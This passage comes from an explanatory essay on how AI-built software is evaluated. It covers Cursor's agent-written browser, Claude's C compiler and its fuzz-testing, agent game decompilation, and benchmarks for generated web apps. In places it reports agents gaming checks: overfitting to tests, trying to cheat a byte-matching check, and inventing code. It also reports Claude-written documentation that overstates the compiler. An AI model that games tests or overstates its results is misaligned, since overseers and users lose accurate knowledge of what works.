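Lin told critics that the system sometimes left the code incomplete, and added a newer version that fixed the build. Some critics noticed that the user names on the latest commits had changed and suspected that people had made the repairs by hand, though the names alone are not enough to tell. *FastRender*'s introductory page also gained build instructions and a warning that the code might be unstable.

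Willison (2026) reported on 19 January, in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that the instructions seemed to have appeared within the past 24 hours. Willison followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated beside one of them. Willison's blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated. Willison called the results "very impressive" and was surprised to see something so capable so soon.

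In the interview, Lin and Willison loaded a GitHub page, Wikipedia and the news site CNN. Willison found all three usable, "if a little slow to display". According to unconfirmed reports online, some pages took a minute to load. Lin acknowledged in a follow-up that the agents had neglected speed until the team gave them explicit instructions and time limits. JavaScript was off during the interview because one of the agents had disabled it while others were still building its engine.

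Willison's two accounts cover five web pages, and at least two of them had visible faults. Even five flawless pages would have been too few to show how reliably the browser handled the rest of the web.

### How far it was built from scratch

Truell had written that the rendering engine was "from-scratch", and listed HTML parsing, CSS, layout, text shaping, painting and a custom JavaScript engine. But the repository showed that FastRender used existing libraries for some of this work. It parsed HTML with a component from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and used other Servo components for parts of its CSS work. HarfBuzz shaped the text, Skia drew the graphics, and Taffy handled flexbox and grid, two common ways of arranging a page.

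Using HarfBuzz and Skia is easy to defend, since Chrome uses both. Using Taffy is harder to reconcile with Truell's description because layout is a central part of an engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen such libraries themselves and should perhaps have written some of those parts, but that the instructions had set no limit. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed one before the other agents had finished writing theirs. The project's own JavaScript code also started from a parser that Lin had written earlier.

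Some critics went further and called FastRender a wrapper around Servo, which was also wrong. According to Lin, the agents were writing the code for ordinary text, block and table layout, the page tree, and resolving conflicts between CSS rules. Willison cited the misplaced plus sign and the other faults as evidence, since a wrapper around an existing engine would not have made such obvious mistakes. Badly connected components can also cause faults, so this is not proof, but the visible flaws made it more likely that the agents had done real work.

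A later run had a list of forbidden libraries, which Lin says corrected the problem.

### Three claims in one announcement

The announcement made one claim about the agents' endurance and two about what they had produced. The endurance claim, that agents can work for a week without stopping, has the best support. Lin told Willison that people could stop a run once it had begun but not steer it, and the repository's history shows an enormous amount of activity. Cursor is the only source for the claim that nobody intervened during the week. People did revise the instructions between runs, and Lin credited humans with the "taste, judgement, and direction" of the research.

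Agents can also work for long periods and achieve little, as Lin's agents of equal rank did. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of a task an AI system can accomplish coherently is a very good indicator of its intelligence. By that standard, a week's work is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that the agents accomplished the task.

It is less clear whether the agents can produce a large, coherent codebase. Lin reported that most commits did not conflict, which Willison saw as the key to using so many agents. But version-control software reports a conflict only when changes affect the same lines, so two agents can write the same function in different files without causing one, even though the duplication makes the code worse. Lin's follow-up gives better evidence. It describes a major reorganisation into separate modules that left the code badly broken,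 and says the agents got it working again within a few days.

However, Lin conceded that the first simple version had settled on a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and blamed the original instructions. One self-described browser expert was harsher, arguing online that the published code's process for redrawing pages ignored web standards and that its design could never support a real engine. embedding-shapes dismissed the code as "AI slop". Both criticisms are opinions from people who read parts of the code, and Lin's account comes from the company that ran the project. Independent programmers could have tested the code's coherence more directly by trying to add features, but nobody has published such a test.

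The agents' browser was not ready for everyday use, and Lin never said it was. "We never intended for it to be a production software or usable," Lin told Willison, describing the browser as a way to study how large numbers of agents work together. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today", but that earlier models could not have done as well.

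A less spectacular example in Lin's article is better evidence that long-running agents can produce useful work. One agent rewrote the video-rendering part of an upcoming Cursor product and made it 25 times faster. Cursor added the code to the product and planned to release it soon, so the company was prepared to rely on it.

### Measuring a browser with conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether software follows a published standard. Browser makers share a public collection called web-platform-tests, with more than a million checks. In one common type, the browser displays two pages that should look identical but use different features. For example, one page may position a green square with flexbox, and the other may draw the same square by a simpler method. If the two pictures differ, the browser fails the test. Other tests use a short JavaScript program to make the browser do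 something and check the result. A separate suite, Test262, covers the JavaScript language.

The basic score is the number of checks passed divided by the number run. It would have shown much more about FastRender in January than five pages could, and it would probably have been low, because a browser with JavaScript switched off fails every test that depends on it. Neither of Lin's articles gives a score. Even small projects can publish one. For example, skift-org's *Vaev*, an experimental engine that supports only a subset of web standards, directs readers to a status page for its results on these tests.

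A pass rate gives an obscure feature with a thousand tests more weight than a common one with ten. This matters because agents can spend their time on rarely used features, as Lin's did when instructed to implement the standards. A high pass rate also does not establish that a browser is fast, secure, or able to handle sites that break the standards.

Developers can also give the tests to the agents as a guide. Willison had called such suites "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI, since an agent can use them to see exactly what is still wrong. If developers do this, an evaluator would need to keep some of the tests hidden from the agents.

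### Smaller browsers and later swarms

embedding-shapes responded to FastRender by building another browser. Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*, described the result on 27 January. In three days, embedding-shapes and a single agent had written 20,000 lines of Rust that could display HTML and CSS. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. It displayed Willison's blog with everything in the right place except for one missing image.

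FastRender had about 80 times as much code as the smaller browser. Its planned scope was also larger and included JavaScript, so the extra code was not all waste. But both browsers could display Willison's blog, and anyone who judged them by size would have expected a far greater difference in what they could do. An experienced programmer directed the agent throughout the smaller project, so it is better evidence of what one person can do with an agent than of what agents can do alone.

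Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's browser led Willison to expect that a small team would build a production-grade one by then, but also to doubt more that such a project needed thousands of agents. When the commenter Imustaskforhelp asked whether any project had shown a benefit from running so many at once, Willison was "still waiting to see concrete evidence".

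Cursor later tried its swarms on SQLite, a widely used database with a huge conformance suite. The agents could automatically check their work against this suite, which served as an oracle, or trusted source of right answers. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a manual review found no shortcuts aimed at passing particular tests, but Cursor had not analysed the code in more depth. The same summary notes that the method depends on having such a suite, which most real work lacks.

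## The C compiler built by Claude agents

A C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run, is much easier to check than a web browser. Several trusted C compilers already exist, so anyone can put the same program through a new compiler and a trusted one and compare the results. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, released a compiler that AI agents had written. Within weeks, compiler specialists had learned far more about it than outsiders have learned about Cursor's browser.

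Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes setting 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. They had no internet access, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library.

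The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, the standard free compiler on Linux. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so a high test score was already known to be weak evidence of a useful compiler.

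### How the agents worked

Each agent ran in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever it finished a task. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose again. No agent was in charge. Cursor's agents had got stuck when they shared a task list as equals, but Carlini's had hundreds of separate failing tests to work on, so an agent could usually find useful work by itself.

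Carlini spent most of the effort on those tests. An agent in a loop will work towards passing whatever tests it is given, and Carlini warned that unless they are nearly perfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks that prevented this. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* objected that a human engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and finding ways round obstacles. The objection is fair because, although Carlini did not write the compiler or correct the agents' code, it took an expert to build the system that detected their mistakes.

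### Using GCC to find the faulty file

The arrangement failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Because the only test was whether the kernel started, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A compiler translates the kernel's thousands of source files one at a time, and files from two different compilers can go into the same kernel. A new testing program compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. With one faulty file among 2,844, halving the number of files to check each time would find it in at most 12 builds. Different random selections led the agents to different faults, so they could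 work in parallel again.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. To find them, Carlini had to use a more elaborate search that tested combinations.

### The limits Carlini published

Carlini's article also lists the compiler's limitations. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demo video used GCC's versions. The compiler failed on some projects, and the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs frequently broke something else.

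Claude wrote all but one paragraph of the project's introductory page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*. The exception, written by a person, advises against using the code, states that "None of it has been validated for correctness," and says the documentation may be false. Claude's text calls the compiler a "drop-in GCC replacement", although Carlini's article says it is not yet one. Claude's text also says that CCC no longer needs GCC's assembler or linker, and that the database PostgreSQL passes all 237 of its regression tests when compiled with CCC. The agents may have improved the compiler after Carlini wrote the article, but the warning that the documentation may be false applies to these claims too.

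### First trials by outsiders

Within hours of the release, someone reported that CCC could not compile the page's example, a program that prints a greeting, on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux. CCC could not find two small files that normally come with a C compiler. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the report drew 288 thumbs-up reactions and comments such as "my job is safe".

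The fault was embarrassing but a poor guide to what CCC could do. When *CCC vs GCC* tested CCC on Linux 6.9, the compiler handled all 2,844 C files without an error. The build then failed at linking with 40,784 errors, which *CCC vs GCC* traced to incorrect entries in CCC's output. Carlini's demo video had used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain why Carlini got a working kernel.

The blogger also compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations on each version. Both versions gave the same answers, but CCC's took two hours and six minutes, while GCC's, with optimisation off, took 10.3 seconds. That makes CCC's version 737 times slower, but the figure is misleading because one operation took 7,432 of CCC's roughly 7,500 seconds. Without that operation, CCC's version was about ten times slower.

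That one operation, a search for rows missing from a second table, took 0.047 seconds in GCC's version and was 158,000 times slower in CCC's. The blogger argues that two delays compounded over a billion steps: each step ran about four times slower because CCC made little use of registers, the processor's fastest storage, and the larger program overflowed the processor's fast memory, which slowed it by another two or three times. But these delays would make the operation only about 12 times slower, however many steps it had, and GCC's version could not have completed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. CCC's version was probably following a much longer procedure, perhaps because CCC had mistranslated the code that chooses between methods. Checking that the two versions gave the same answers would not have revealed that fault.

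### Lattner's reading of the code

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and Clang, the C compiler built on it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) studied CCC's source code and change history.

Most compilers read a program's text into a tree, convert the tree into a simpler internal language called an intermediate representation, improve it, and then generate instructions for a particular processor. Lattner found that CCC's first major commit had already laid out this structure and that later work kept to it. Many of the internal names come from LLVM. Lattner called CCC a "competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and thought this remarkable for an AI system.

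Lattner learned more from CCC's mistakes. One part of the compiler tries to optimize programs by parsing the generated assembly text, when it should work on the intermediate representation. The parser handles errors poorly and gets some unusual cases wrong. The most serious problem, Lattner concluded, is that CCC does not read system headers, the files that declare what the operating system provides, and instead has the details its tests needed hard-coded. These headers are harder to parse than ordinary code.

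This is overfitting, which means fitting the tests at the expense of the general task. It can easily happen when agents see the tests and work until the tests pass. A special case for one test raises the score as much as a general repair does, and is often quicker to write. Lattner predicted that CCC would not work well on programs very different from those in its test suite.

Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a writer who has built commercial compilers, describes another flaw that is hard to see from the source code. CCC contains code for a standard optimisation that calculates a repeated expression only once. In a few trials, the compiled programs still calculated it every time, so that code seemed to have no effect. The source is well organised, and each of its 32 folders has a guide, 560 lines long on average. Anyone judging CCC by its source code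 and documentation would have credited it with an ability it seemed to lack.

Critics also objected that Claude had learned from existing compilers and was only reproducing them. Lattner agrees that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, but dismisses the criticism because he learned from GCC himself when building Clang. *Shape of Code* searched for some of CCC's comments elsewhere and found no matches, though Lattner mentions reports that some of CCC's standard files closely resemble existing ones. CCC is good evidence that agents can build a large program of a well-documented kind, but because Claude had learned from existing compilers, it is much weaker evidence that they could design a new kind.

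### How fuzzing finds miscompilations

The most dangerous fault in a compiler is a miscompilation, in which the compiler reports no error but translates a valid program into instructions that do something else. The programmer may spend days looking for a mistake in source code that is correct.

Fuzzing, which means testing a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs, is a good way to find miscompilations. For a compiler, the inputs are themselves programs. The difficulty is knowing what a program that nobody has seen before ought to do. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, solves this by differential testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe the procedure:

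1. Csmith writes a random C program.
2. Two or more compilers translate it.
3. The tester runs each version. At the end, each prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of most of the program's shared variables.
4. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester can usually assume that the majority is right.

This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as adding one to the largest possible signed integer. Two correct compilers can treat these differently, and the tester would then report a fault that does not exist. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding such cases.

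Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the compilers share. YARPGen, a later tool, avoids this problem by computing what each program should print.

Established compilers fail these tests too. Csmith found more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler Yang and colleagues tested miscompiled some valid programs. They concluded that fixed test suites were inadequate because they contain too few unusual combinations of features. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) reports over 220 more bugs. A few miscompilations therefore do not prove that a compiler is bad, and their frequency and type are more informative.

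### From 14 failures in 101 to none in 200,000

John Regehr became curious about CCC after seeing someone else's results on the project's page. CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and five of 101 from YARPGen, both tools made by Regehr's research group. Regehr (2026) thought this "seemed pretty bad".

A compiler can miscompile 14% of random programs and still pass 99% of a test suite. A typical test checks one feature, while a random program combines many, and one error is enough to make its output wrong. If, hypothetically, each program contained 100 operations and CCC got each one wrong 0.15% of the time, about 14% of programs would fail. The 14% is therefore not the share of ordinary programs that CCC would miscompile.

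Regehr connected YARPGen and CCC in a loop, so that CCC compiled one random program after another. Random programs are too long to study, so whenever CCC miscompiled one, Regehr used a tool called C-Vise to shorten it. C-Vise keeps removing pieces for as long as the failure remains, typically until only a few lines are left. One of the shortened programs looks like this, with clearer names than in the original:

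```c
int printf(const char *, ...);

unsigned long long total;
unsigned big = 3357492005;
int quotient;

void mix(long long *sum, int value) { *sum ^= value; }

int main() {
    quotient = big / (long)3;
    mix(&total, quotient);
    printf("%llu\n", total);
}
```

The program divides 3,357,492,005 by three. C discards the remainder, so the result is 1,119,164,001. The function `mix` combines this result with `total`, which starts at zero, so the number does not change. The program should print 1119164001, but the version compiled by CCC printed something else.

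Regehr does not say which fault caused this, but one of those that came to light fits closely. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. To divide a positive number n by three, a common shortcut multiplies it by 1,431,655,766, divides by 2^32, which is very quick for a processor, and drops the fraction:

n × 1,431,655,766 / 2^32 = n/3 + 2n / (3 × 2^32)

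The last term is an error. For numbers up to 2,147,483,647, the largest a signed 32-bit integer can hold, it is less than one third, too small to push the result up to the next whole number. For 3,357,492,005 the error is about 0.52, which makes the result 1,119,164,002.19 instead of 1,119,164,001.67. Dropping the fraction then leaves an answer that is one too high. CCC checked whether a number was small enough for this kind of shortcut, but the check wrongly accepted many unsigned numbers above the limit.

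CCC also ignored conversions to smaller types when it worked out in advance which branch of a program would run. For example, 256 is too large for an 8-bit integer and becomes 0 when converted to one, but CCC would still have treated it as 256 and could have chosen the wrong branch.

Regehr gave each shortened program to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and asked it to fix the fault and add a test. Codex had GCC and LLVM as references but no other guidance. Codex went badly wrong once, when C-Vise had shortened a program into one with undefined behaviour. Regehr noticed and discarded that attempt. After 11 fixes, YARPGen ran overnight and found no miscompilation in about 200,000 programs. He then ran Csmith overnight, with the same result.

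| Tool | Source of the right answer | Miscompiled in the earlier run | Miscompiled after 11 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith | Other compilers | 14 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |
| YARPGen | Its own prediction | 5 of 101 | 0 of about 200,000 |

The Csmith result is the stronger evidence, because all 11 fixes came from failures YARPGen found. If Codex had only patched CCC to handle those particular programs, Csmith would probably have kept finding faults.

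The calculation used for five flawless runs shows that 200,000 programs without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1.5 in 100,000 for each kind of program. The earlier figures were roughly 14% and 5%.

### What the clean runs leave open

The bound applies only to the kinds of program each tool generates. When Yang and colleagues described Csmith, its programs did not use text strings, numbers with decimal fractions, recursion or memory requested at run time, all of which are common in real software. CCC's introductory page describes a fault that neither tool would be likely to find. CCC accepts but ignores C's marker for data that several parts of a program may change at the same time. A program that depends on the marker could compile without any warning and occasionally corrupt its data.

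Both tools also generate only valid programs, but a compiler must also reject many invalid ones. *Shape of Code* tried CCC on obscure features of C, most of which it handled, and then on code that breaks the language's rules. CCC accepted much of that code, including arithmetic on whole records and two definitions of the same name in one place. *Shape of Code* suggests that Claude learned mainly from published code, which rarely contains such errors. A programmer who relied on CCC would lose many of the warnings that catch ordinary mistakes.

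A clean run is also easier for a simple compiler. Regehr says that most of the bugs fuzzing finds in production compilers are in their optimisers, which rearrange a program to make it faster, and that CCC barely optimises. Even so, according to Codex's summaries, seven of the 11 faults were in steps meant to speed up the program.

Regehr called the 11 faults basic mistakes that someone would make without reading the C standard closely, and could not recall ever finding a similar one in GCC. None of them was apparent from the 99% scores. Regehr wrote that CCC "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers.

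But the faults were also easy to fix. Regehr does not program in Rust and did not try to understand the code, yet removed every miscompilation that two specialised tools could find overnight. Regehr had not been sure this would be possible, because the agents might have built CCC so closely around its tests that nobody could extend it to C in general. Lattner had predicted something similar two weeks earlier. The clean runs are evidence against that prediction for the core of the language, but they do not test the system headers that worried Lattner most. The 14% failure rate therefore did not show that the design was worthless.

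Carlini had found repairs much harder, but he often asked for new abilities, such as generating compact 16-bit code. Each of Regehr's requests concerned one small error and came with a short program that showed exactly when it occurred. Regehr does not know whether Codex's fixes are good beyond passing the tests.

### Rebuilding games from the finished program

By October 2026, hobbyists were using newer models to decompile old video games, rebuilding their source code with the original game as the reference. The finished game contains only instructions for the processor, and the goal is source code that a person can read and change. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the rebuilt code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original with the same compiler and settings.

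TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains why this suits agents. Comparing the instructions gives a clear pass or fail, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading its work. The comparison is also a stronger check than fuzzing, because identical instructions behave identically on every input, while 200,000 random inputs still leave some untested.

Matching a moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, announced its closure on 15 October because AI had broken the community side of the work. Its administrator, known as Encounter, acknowledged that AI could speed up decompilation significantly with human guidance and review, but complained that people were taking over volunteers' unfinished projects and rushing out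 "half-baked, barely-functional" versions. TechSpot notes that many of the recent successes build on five or six years of volunteers' work. Those successes are therefore weaker evidence of what agents can do from scratch.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, first without a strict check and then with one. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). For the first month, three agents rebuilt the code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt game started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was very easy to read.

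Heumann mistook this progress for a sign of quality. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with far slower searches. The reviewing agent had the original game to compare with, but Heumann had also asked for modernised code, so some differences were legitimate, and nobody had defined which ones. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment without checking the change against the original.

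Heumann then introduced an automatic check that compared each function (a named piece of the program) with the original. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte, and Heumann said the game was fully playable. The functions that don't match may still be correct, since different instructions can do the same job, but the check cannot confirm that they are. The project took three months and, by Heumann's estimate, 600 to 700 billion tokens.

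### Clones of office and design software

AI-written copies of well-known commercial software appeared in the same month. TechSpot's *Software is over* reports that the developer Brandon Thomas set out to replace seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* reports that Thomas then released substitutes for Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, written in Rust with Claude Opus 5.5. Koebler calls the clones of Adobe and Microsoft products circulating that month "mostly-functional".

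A clone of this kind is new code with its own design, so its bytes will never match the original's, even if it does everything the original does. Developers can still check parts of it. They could load thousands of spreadsheets into Excel and its clone and compare every cell, much as Csmith compares compilers, or apply the same filter to a photograph in Photoshop and its clone and compare the pixels. But no single comparison covers all of Photoshop or Word, and developers can only test the features they think of. Users discover what else is missing when they try to do their own work.

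Downes (2026) describes such an experience in a comment also titled *Software is over*, after trying Thomas's replacement for Lightroom, Adobe's program for organising and editing photographs. The replacement could not import the RAW files from Downes's camera, which hold the unprocessed data that many photographers prefer to edit. It offered the compressed JPG copies instead, but Downes did not consider them a real substitute. A demo that used JPG photographs would not have revealed the problem. Otherwise, Downes found that the program performed much like other alternatives to Adobe's software, and thought it might need a year to catch up, not a month.

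One missing format does not show how well the rest of the program works, and some people rejected the clones on less evidence. In *So all software is free as in money now?*, Duggan (2026) recalls a friend saying that someone had used AI to make a free version of Adobe's software. Duggan dismissed the idea as stupid before trying the software, because every supposedly easy solution to a hard problem had turned out to have a catch.

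## Generated web apps that look right and do not work

A generated shop page displays twelve jackets beside a price filter. When a customer picks "under $50", the menu closes and its label changes, but all twelve jackets stay on the page. On another page, the customer removes a jacket from the cart, but the total still includes its price. Both pages respond to the click, which may satisfy someone watching a demo.

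A screenshot taken before the click cannot reveal either fault, because a working page would look the same. One taken afterwards helps only a viewer who knows what should have changed. A list of twelve jackets, for example, looks correct unless the viewer checks the prices against the filter.

A page can also hide a fault by displaying a message that confirms a booking it hasn't saved. *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that test websites, puts a booking confirmation message under "interaction", but a new project appearing in the user's list under "functionality".

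### Turning requirements into a graph

*WebRISE* (June 2026) describes a benchmark based on what should change when someone uses a page. Each of its 442 tasks asks a model for one self-contained web page, such as a productivity tool or a social site. The WebRISE team first lists what the page must do. Some requirements are stated in the request, such as letting customers filter by price. Others are implied, such as lowering the total when an item is removed from the cart, which few people would think to ask for but everyone expects. Of the 5,271 requirements, 2,995 are implied.

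The team then turns each list into a graph. A state is a condition of the page that matters to some requirement, such as a cart with one item selected. A transition is a change from one state to another that a user brings about, such as unselecting that item. The average task has 12.4 transitions, and the tester tries each one in the same way:

1. It brings the page to the starting state by replaying actions that have already worked.
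2. It takes a screenshot and checks that the page is ready.
3. An AI agent receives a goal in plain words, such as "unselect the jacket", and a list of the page's current controls. It works out for itself what to click, so the same test suits pages with different layouts.
4. Software logs every change to the page's structure while the agent acts, and takes a second screenshot once the page has settled.
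5. An AI judge compares the log and the two screenshots with the expected result.

The log can show things a screenshot misses, such as a loading message that appeared for half a second or a button that looks grey but still works. The screenshots confirm that the user would see the right outcome. A check does not count as passed if the judge is uncertain about it.

A transition passes only if the agent completes the action and every check succeeds. It fails if any check fails. The tester marks it as blocked if the agent cannot complete the action, typically because a control is missing or unresponsive, and as skipped if the page never reaches the starting state.

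### A cart worked by hand

A shopping cart might hold one $40 jacket, already selected for purchase. A small graph for it could have four states: the starting cart, a cart with nothing selected, a cart with two jackets, and a confirmed order. When the customer unselects the jacket, the page might clear the tick box but fail to update the total.

| Transition | Expected result | Outcome on the faulty page |
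|---|---|---|
| 1. Unselect the jacket | Total $0, checkout disabled | Fail: total still $40 |
| 2. Select it again | Total $40, checkout enabled | Skipped |
| 3. Change the quantity from one to two | Total $80 | Pass |
| 4. Pay for both | Order confirmed | Pass |

Transition validity is the share of transitions that pass:

T = (transitions passed / all transitions) × 100 = 2/4 × 100 = 50%

Requirement coverage, R, is the share of requirements for which every linked check passes. The request might state three requirements: customers can choose which items to pay for (transitions 1 and 2), change the quantity (3) and pay (4). The page meets two of these. It meets only the last of three implied requirements: the total updates with the selection (1), nobody can check out with nothing selected (1), and the total updates with the quantity (3). Coverage is 67% for stated requirements, 33% for implied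 ones and 50% overall.

This page would have passed a test that only checked whether the jacket could be unselected. But a single fault made it fail two transitions, because the tester never got to try the second. So a score of 50% does not mean that half the transitions have their own faults.

*WebRISE* includes a similar real case. After the agent deselected the only item, the checkbox cleared, but the price breakdown stayed the same and the checkout button still worked.

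### Looks and function in the results

WebRISE tested 14 models. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 65.6% of transitions and met 66.3% of requirements when the request came with a video of someone using such a page. From a text request alone, it passed 60.3% of transitions. WebRISE made each video from transitions in the task's own graph, so the model had seen part of what the tester would try. Across all the models, video raised coverage of implied requirements from 43.0% to 53.6%, and of stated ones from 56.4% to 61.3%.

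The benchmark also scores each page's appearance. These results come from requests that included a written plan of the layout:

| Model | Visual quality (0–100) | Transitions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3 | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.8 | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 54.3% |

Someone choosing by appearance would have ranked the Qwen model just behind GPT-5.5 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus's pages passed three and a half times as many transitions as Qwen's.

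*WebRISE* concludes that visual quality is no proxy for behaviour, but this conclusion depends heavily on the Qwen model, which did much better with other kinds of request (49.5% with video). Across the 14 models in this set-up, the correlation between visual quality and transitions passed is only 0.13 with the Qwen model included and 0.55 without it. Models that make better-looking pages do tend to make pages that work better, but the exceptions are large enough to lead to a bad decision. For these requests, the visual score also depends most on whether the page follows the layout plan, so it is not purely a measure of beauty.

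The team sorted the failures of GPT-5.5 and another strong model, Kimi K2.6. In the largest group, pages had the right controls, but using them updated the wrong thing or nothing. The second largest group involved feedback and limits, such as error messages and disabled buttons. Seeing a filter, a cart and a checkout button tells a viewer only that the controls exist, which these models usually got right.

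### Planted faults

To see whether the graphs detect faults that simpler tests miss, WebRISE planted 25 state-tracking faults in pages that had passed. It then ran its own tester and one that checks a list of expected results, in the style of the earlier benchmark WebGen-Bench.

| Method | Faults caught, of 25 |
|---|---|
| WebRISE's graph | 16 |
| Checklist, counting any answer other than a clear yes | 8 |
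| Checklist, counting only a clear no | 1 |

The comparison favours the graph, because the team chose the kind of fault that its graphs were designed to catch. With only 25 faults, the true detection rate could lie between about 45% and 80%. In a separate check on 100 pages with planted faults, the same tester caught 95, so the rate must depend heavily on which faults are planted. Even a tester made for the purpose missed nine of the 25 faults in the comparison, so a page that passes every transition may still have faults.

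The pages in this benchmark also run entirely in the browser, with no accounts, no database and no other customers who might buy the last jacket.

### Complete apps with accounts and payments

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building whole applications. Each of its 100 specifications describes an app in the words of a non-technical customer, such as one for reserving parking spaces or approving a company's purchases. The model has up to five hours to build the app, with a terminal, a browser, a database, and test versions of payment and email services. An AI agent then tests the finished app by pointing and clicking.

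The tests consist of 964 workflows of about ten steps each. One workflow for a social network has the agent create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out. In the original scoring, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, and an app's score was the percentage of its workflows that passed. The researchers reported results for 50 of the apps and kept the other 50 for validation.

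GPT-5.3-Codex did best of 16 models, with 61.8%. The most striking comparison was between Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, which were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing software, but 42.7 points apart here (57.6% against 14.9%). Someone who had read only the SWE-bench scores would have expected little difference between their apps.

Part of the explanation is that when a model builds an app from scratch, one mistake can disable everything else. If login fails, for example, users can't reach the other features. Among the five weakest models, 73.2% of apps scored zero, compared with 12.8% among the five strongest. Tran and colleagues found that better models had higher averages mainly because they produced fewer complete failures. Results for the same model also varied widely from app to app. GPT-5.2 averaged 53.5% across 50 apps, but six were perfect and nine scored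 zero, so a demo of one app would have been a poor guide to the rest.

In apps that started, 46.7% of failed workflows involved a missing feature, and 20.4% involved a problem with signing up, logging in or getting the right kind of account. In another 14.8%, the app refused something it should have allowed, often because database permissions were set wrongly. Only 6.0% came from faults in display or navigation, the kind a viewer is most likely to notice in a short look.

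Models that opened their own apps in a browser more often while building them also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per app, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 37.9%, used it 9.4 times. More capable models may simply test more, so the correlation does not prove that more testing would have helped the weaker ones.

### Nine months later

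The gap has narrowed quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard of Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on 3 December, with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (80.88%) and Gemini 4 Neon (80.23%). The test covers only 50 apps, so the order of these three is uncertain.

Cheaper and weaker models have improved more. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.4% in March, and Claude Haiku 5.5 now scores 76.59%. MiniMax-M4 scores 76.43%, about seven points behind the leader, while the model it succeeds trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 42.7 points. Anyone who still judges these model families by their March apps is badly underrating them.

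These comparisons probably understate the progress, because the grading became stricter on 23 November. A workflow now passes only if every step succeeds. When Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, regraded existing apps under the new rules, all the scores fell.

But 83.52% is the average share of workflows that pass, and Vals AI reports that no model consistently produces apps that pass every test. The share of apps that work completely is more useful to a customer who needs the whole app. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for nine models on tasks taken from real use of AI app builders. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right on the first try 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42% of the time. Both models are now several versions old.

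### When the tester is wrong

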